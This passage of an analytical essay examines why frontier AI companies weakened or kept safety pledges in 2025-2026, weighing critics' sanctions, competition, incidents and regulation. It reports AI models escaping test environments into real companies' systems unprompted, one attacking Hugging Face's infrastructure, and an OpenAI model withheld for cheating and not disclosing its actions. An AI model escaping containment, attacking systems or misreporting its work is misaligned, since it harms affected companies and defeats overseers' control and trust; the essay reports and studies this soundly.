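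Such clauses make each company's restraint depend on its least careful rival, but the outcome also depends on where the companies start. Suppose two companies would each keep a strong safeguard as long as the other did. If both start with it, neither has a reason to drop it. If both start without it and wait for the other, neither will adopt it, even though their preferences are the same as in the first case. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic's new policy changes the starting point. The company used to begin with strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals did not match them. It now begins with weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals do or if it has a clear lead.

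The new policy also added obligations. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report that assesses the overall danger from its models, including some it uses only internally, and explains why it decided to proceed. It must also publish a list of nonbinding safety goals. Existing safeguards stay in place, and Anthropic promises to match a competitor's better ones if it can do so at similar cost. But protection strong enough to stop a foreign government from stealing a model has become a recommendation to the whole industry.

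Williams and Freund reacted badly to the change at first but became more positive on closer reading. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they think it is better to be honest about this than to leave in place a promise the company would not keep. Their main regret is that dropping the pledge lowers the reputational stakes. A company that released a dangerous model after promising to pause would have faced a public outcry, but one that releases it after publicly reporting that the risk is too high will probably face less of one.

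Anthropic withdrew its promise openly, before breaking it. Some people lost trust in the company, but the commitment model by Han and colleagues has no penalty for a team that keeps its pledge for two and a half years and then withdraws it. Any system that punishes only broken promises has this weakness.

Williams and Freund feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. By July 2026, the index's reviewers had concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause near specified danger thresholds. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. It is unknown whether the other three copied Anthropic, since they face the same competition and could have reached the same conclusion separately.

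A grade is a sanction only if it falls when conduct gets worse. Yet all four companies had better grades for their safety frameworks than a year earlier:

| Company | Safety frameworks, July 2025 | Safety frameworks, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- |

The grade combines several indicators, so improvements elsewhere in a framework can outweigh a weaker pledge. The institute may also have changed how it grades. But a manager who looked only at the grade would conclude that the company was right to revise its framework.

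The overall grades are also a poor guide to the industry's direction. Six of the seven companies in the 2025 edition scored slightly higher in July 2026, with xAI the exception. But of the eight companies graded in both winter 2025 and July 2026, four had fallen and only Meta had risen. The reviewers also have a known point of view, since several are prominent advocates of stronger action against catastrophic risk. The French company Mistral, which got an F, complained that the index penalises developers who publish their models for others to modify. Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, says that the survey it sends to companies is affecting their internal discussions, but the institute has an interest in saying so, and four of the nine companies, including xAI, didn't complete the survey.

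### Letters, resignations and pauses

Pressure for restraint grew again in the summer of 2026, this time largely from inside the companies. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading developers signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. Signing a letter with so many others carries little risk for each person.

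In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. Coxon wrote that staff at OpenAI had not taken the danger to heart, while staff at Anthropic understood it but were "locked in a race to get there first".

Two senior colleagues who stayed at Anthropic publicly backed parts of this account. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%. Marks, who had rebuked xAI the year before, wrote that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. This post is better evidence of what Marks believes than the earlier criticism of a rival, which was in line with Anthropic's interests, because it risked embarrassing Anthropic just before the company sold shares to the public.

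By then, AI models had broken out of secure test environments at more than one developer and into the systems of real companies, although nobody had told them to. One of them attacked the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause training while they investigated, which Nolan attributes partly to growing concern among employees. But OpenAI also began training a much more powerful model on 28 August.

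In late September, OpenAI cancelled the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model the day before its planned debut. TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, says that the model departed from its instructions too often, tended to cheat and did not always disclose what it had done. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold it back, since a model that ignores instructions is a bad product. Still, the decision was costly and of the kind critics had been asking for. OpenAI released a cheaper model in its place that followed instructions more closely.

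OpenAI also paused training of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, it said that it now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and requires staff to review a model before colleagues can use it and again before the public can.

Other critics tried to deter carelessness by depriving the companies of staff. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, quit and called its culture broken. In October the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio urged employees who put safety first to leave the leading developers. If many of them did, the companies would lose their internal critics along with scarce skills. In the worked example, halving the strict minority from 20% to 10% leaves lax people with a 0.05 chance of punishment and careful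 people with 0.045, so there is almost no pressure left to be careful. Bengio's advice makes sense if losing these employees' skills would put more pressure on a company than their criticism from inside. Researchers whose managers already ignore their objections would lose little influence by leaving.

In November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed legislation that would require outside testing, let the government block risky training runs and make developers wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The proposal follows from the reasons Anthropic gave in February, because a rule that binds everybody removes the disadvantage of slowing down alone. Williams and Freund had argued in the spring that a company with those reasons should be pushing harder for regulation. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed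 the plan as "regulatory capture", meaning it would let a dominant company write the rules for its competitors.

### Separating the causes

Sanctions, competition, incidents and law often influenced companies at the same time, so no single case can show which mattered most. Their timing and how much the companies gave up allow some rough judgements.

| Change | Pressure from critics | Other causes | Most likely explanation |
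|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve companies adopt safety frameworks | Little on record | Government summits, and later laws | Governments, helped by the low cost |
| xAI publishes a report on Grok 4 | Rebuke by rivals' researchers a month earlier | Its pledge in Seoul | Criticism, probably |
| OpenAI amends its Pentagon contract | Backlash in the preceding three days | The Pentagon did not object | Criticism |
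| Four companies weaken pause pledges | Reviewers and others objected | Competition, and no law binding rivals | Competition |
| OpenAI and Anthropic pause some training | Employees' letter and resignations | Models had broken out of tests | Incidents, with help from employees |

In the two cases where criticism probably worked, the company only had to publish a document or accept a contract clause that the other side didn't mind. Critics failed when they wanted companies to keep a promise that might have halted the companies' work. Competition would produce this pattern, because a company in a race drops demanding precautions and keeps easy ones, but weak sanctions would produce it even without a race. We can't tell which explanation is right without a developer that faced strong criticism but had no close rivals, and there isn't one.

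Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms does not fit the pattern, since the company kept an expensive commitment under pressure. It may have acted on principle, or out of concern for its staff, who had joined a company known for caution. It may also have expected customers to reward it. If so, competition can support a strict norm when enough buyers care about it.

Incidents explain the timing of the pauses better than sanctions do. Employees had been resigning over safety for years, mostly from OpenAI, without any comparable halt in training. The companies that paused in 2026 were those whose models had misbehaved, and they presented the pauses as time to investigate. But employees had to learn of the incidents and care about them, and a company whose employees were indifferent might have fixed the fault and continued training. Incidents and sanctions may therefore work together, because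 an incident gives critics something specific to point to.

From about 2026, the record is harder to interpret because a company that keeps publishing safety documents may be following a norm or obeying the law. Williams and Freund note that California and the European Union now expect developers to report broadly what Anthropic's Risk Reports contain. OpenAI and Anthropic also had to prepare to disclose their risks to investors before selling shares.

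The public record is also incomplete. The press reports boycotts and resignations but rarely learns of a manager who quietly delays a release for fear of criticism, so the record could understate how much the expectation of sanctions restrains companies. It could also overstate the effect of actual sanctions, because the many complaints that companies ignore are seldom reported.

### Whether competition counts as instability

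AI companies' retreat from their pause pledges looks like a norm weakening in unstable times. But competition among these companies is only partly the kind of instability that the theories of threat and disorder describe.

Competition between AI companies fits the theory of tightness badly, because the threat in that theory's model hits everyone whatever they do. A rival's progress hurts only those who fall behind, and each company can reduce its own danger by being less careful. The race models describe that incentive directly and predict that companies will cut corners even without a crisis. OpenAI and Anthropic were already rivals in 2023, when the frameworks began to spread, so rivalry alone cannot explain why the pledges were strong that year and weaker in 2026. Something else must have changed, such as the amount of money at stake, how soon the companies expected a decisive breakthrough,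 or how likely they thought governments were to restrain their rivals.

The last of these comes closest to Elias's view that restraint depends on an authority able to stop people who break the rules. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on Anthropic's new policy, wrote that sufficient regulation did not look likely. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no company can slow down alone without help from regulators. If companies made their pledges partly in the hope of regulation, losing that hope would weaken the pledges even if competition had not increased. This is an inference from what executives said, and they had an obvious interest in blaming governments and rivals.

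Competition matches the model by Zimmaro and colleagues more closely, because companies give up more by showing restraint when a delay of a few weeks can lose them a market. From their simulations, one would expect companies to split into careful and careless groups. The index does show a wide gap between Anthropic (2.66) and xAI (0.65), which had grown by about 0.6 points over the previous year. But the four leading companies weakened their pledges together, which looks more like a general retreat than a split.

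People's view of what the danger is may matter more than whether the times are unstable. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that falling behind would be bad for safety. On that view delay is a threat, and even a cautious employee has a reason to oppose it. By September, after models had escaped from their test environments, it was easier to see carelessness as the threat. Two companies that had dropped or weakened their promises to pause were by then pausing some of their training.
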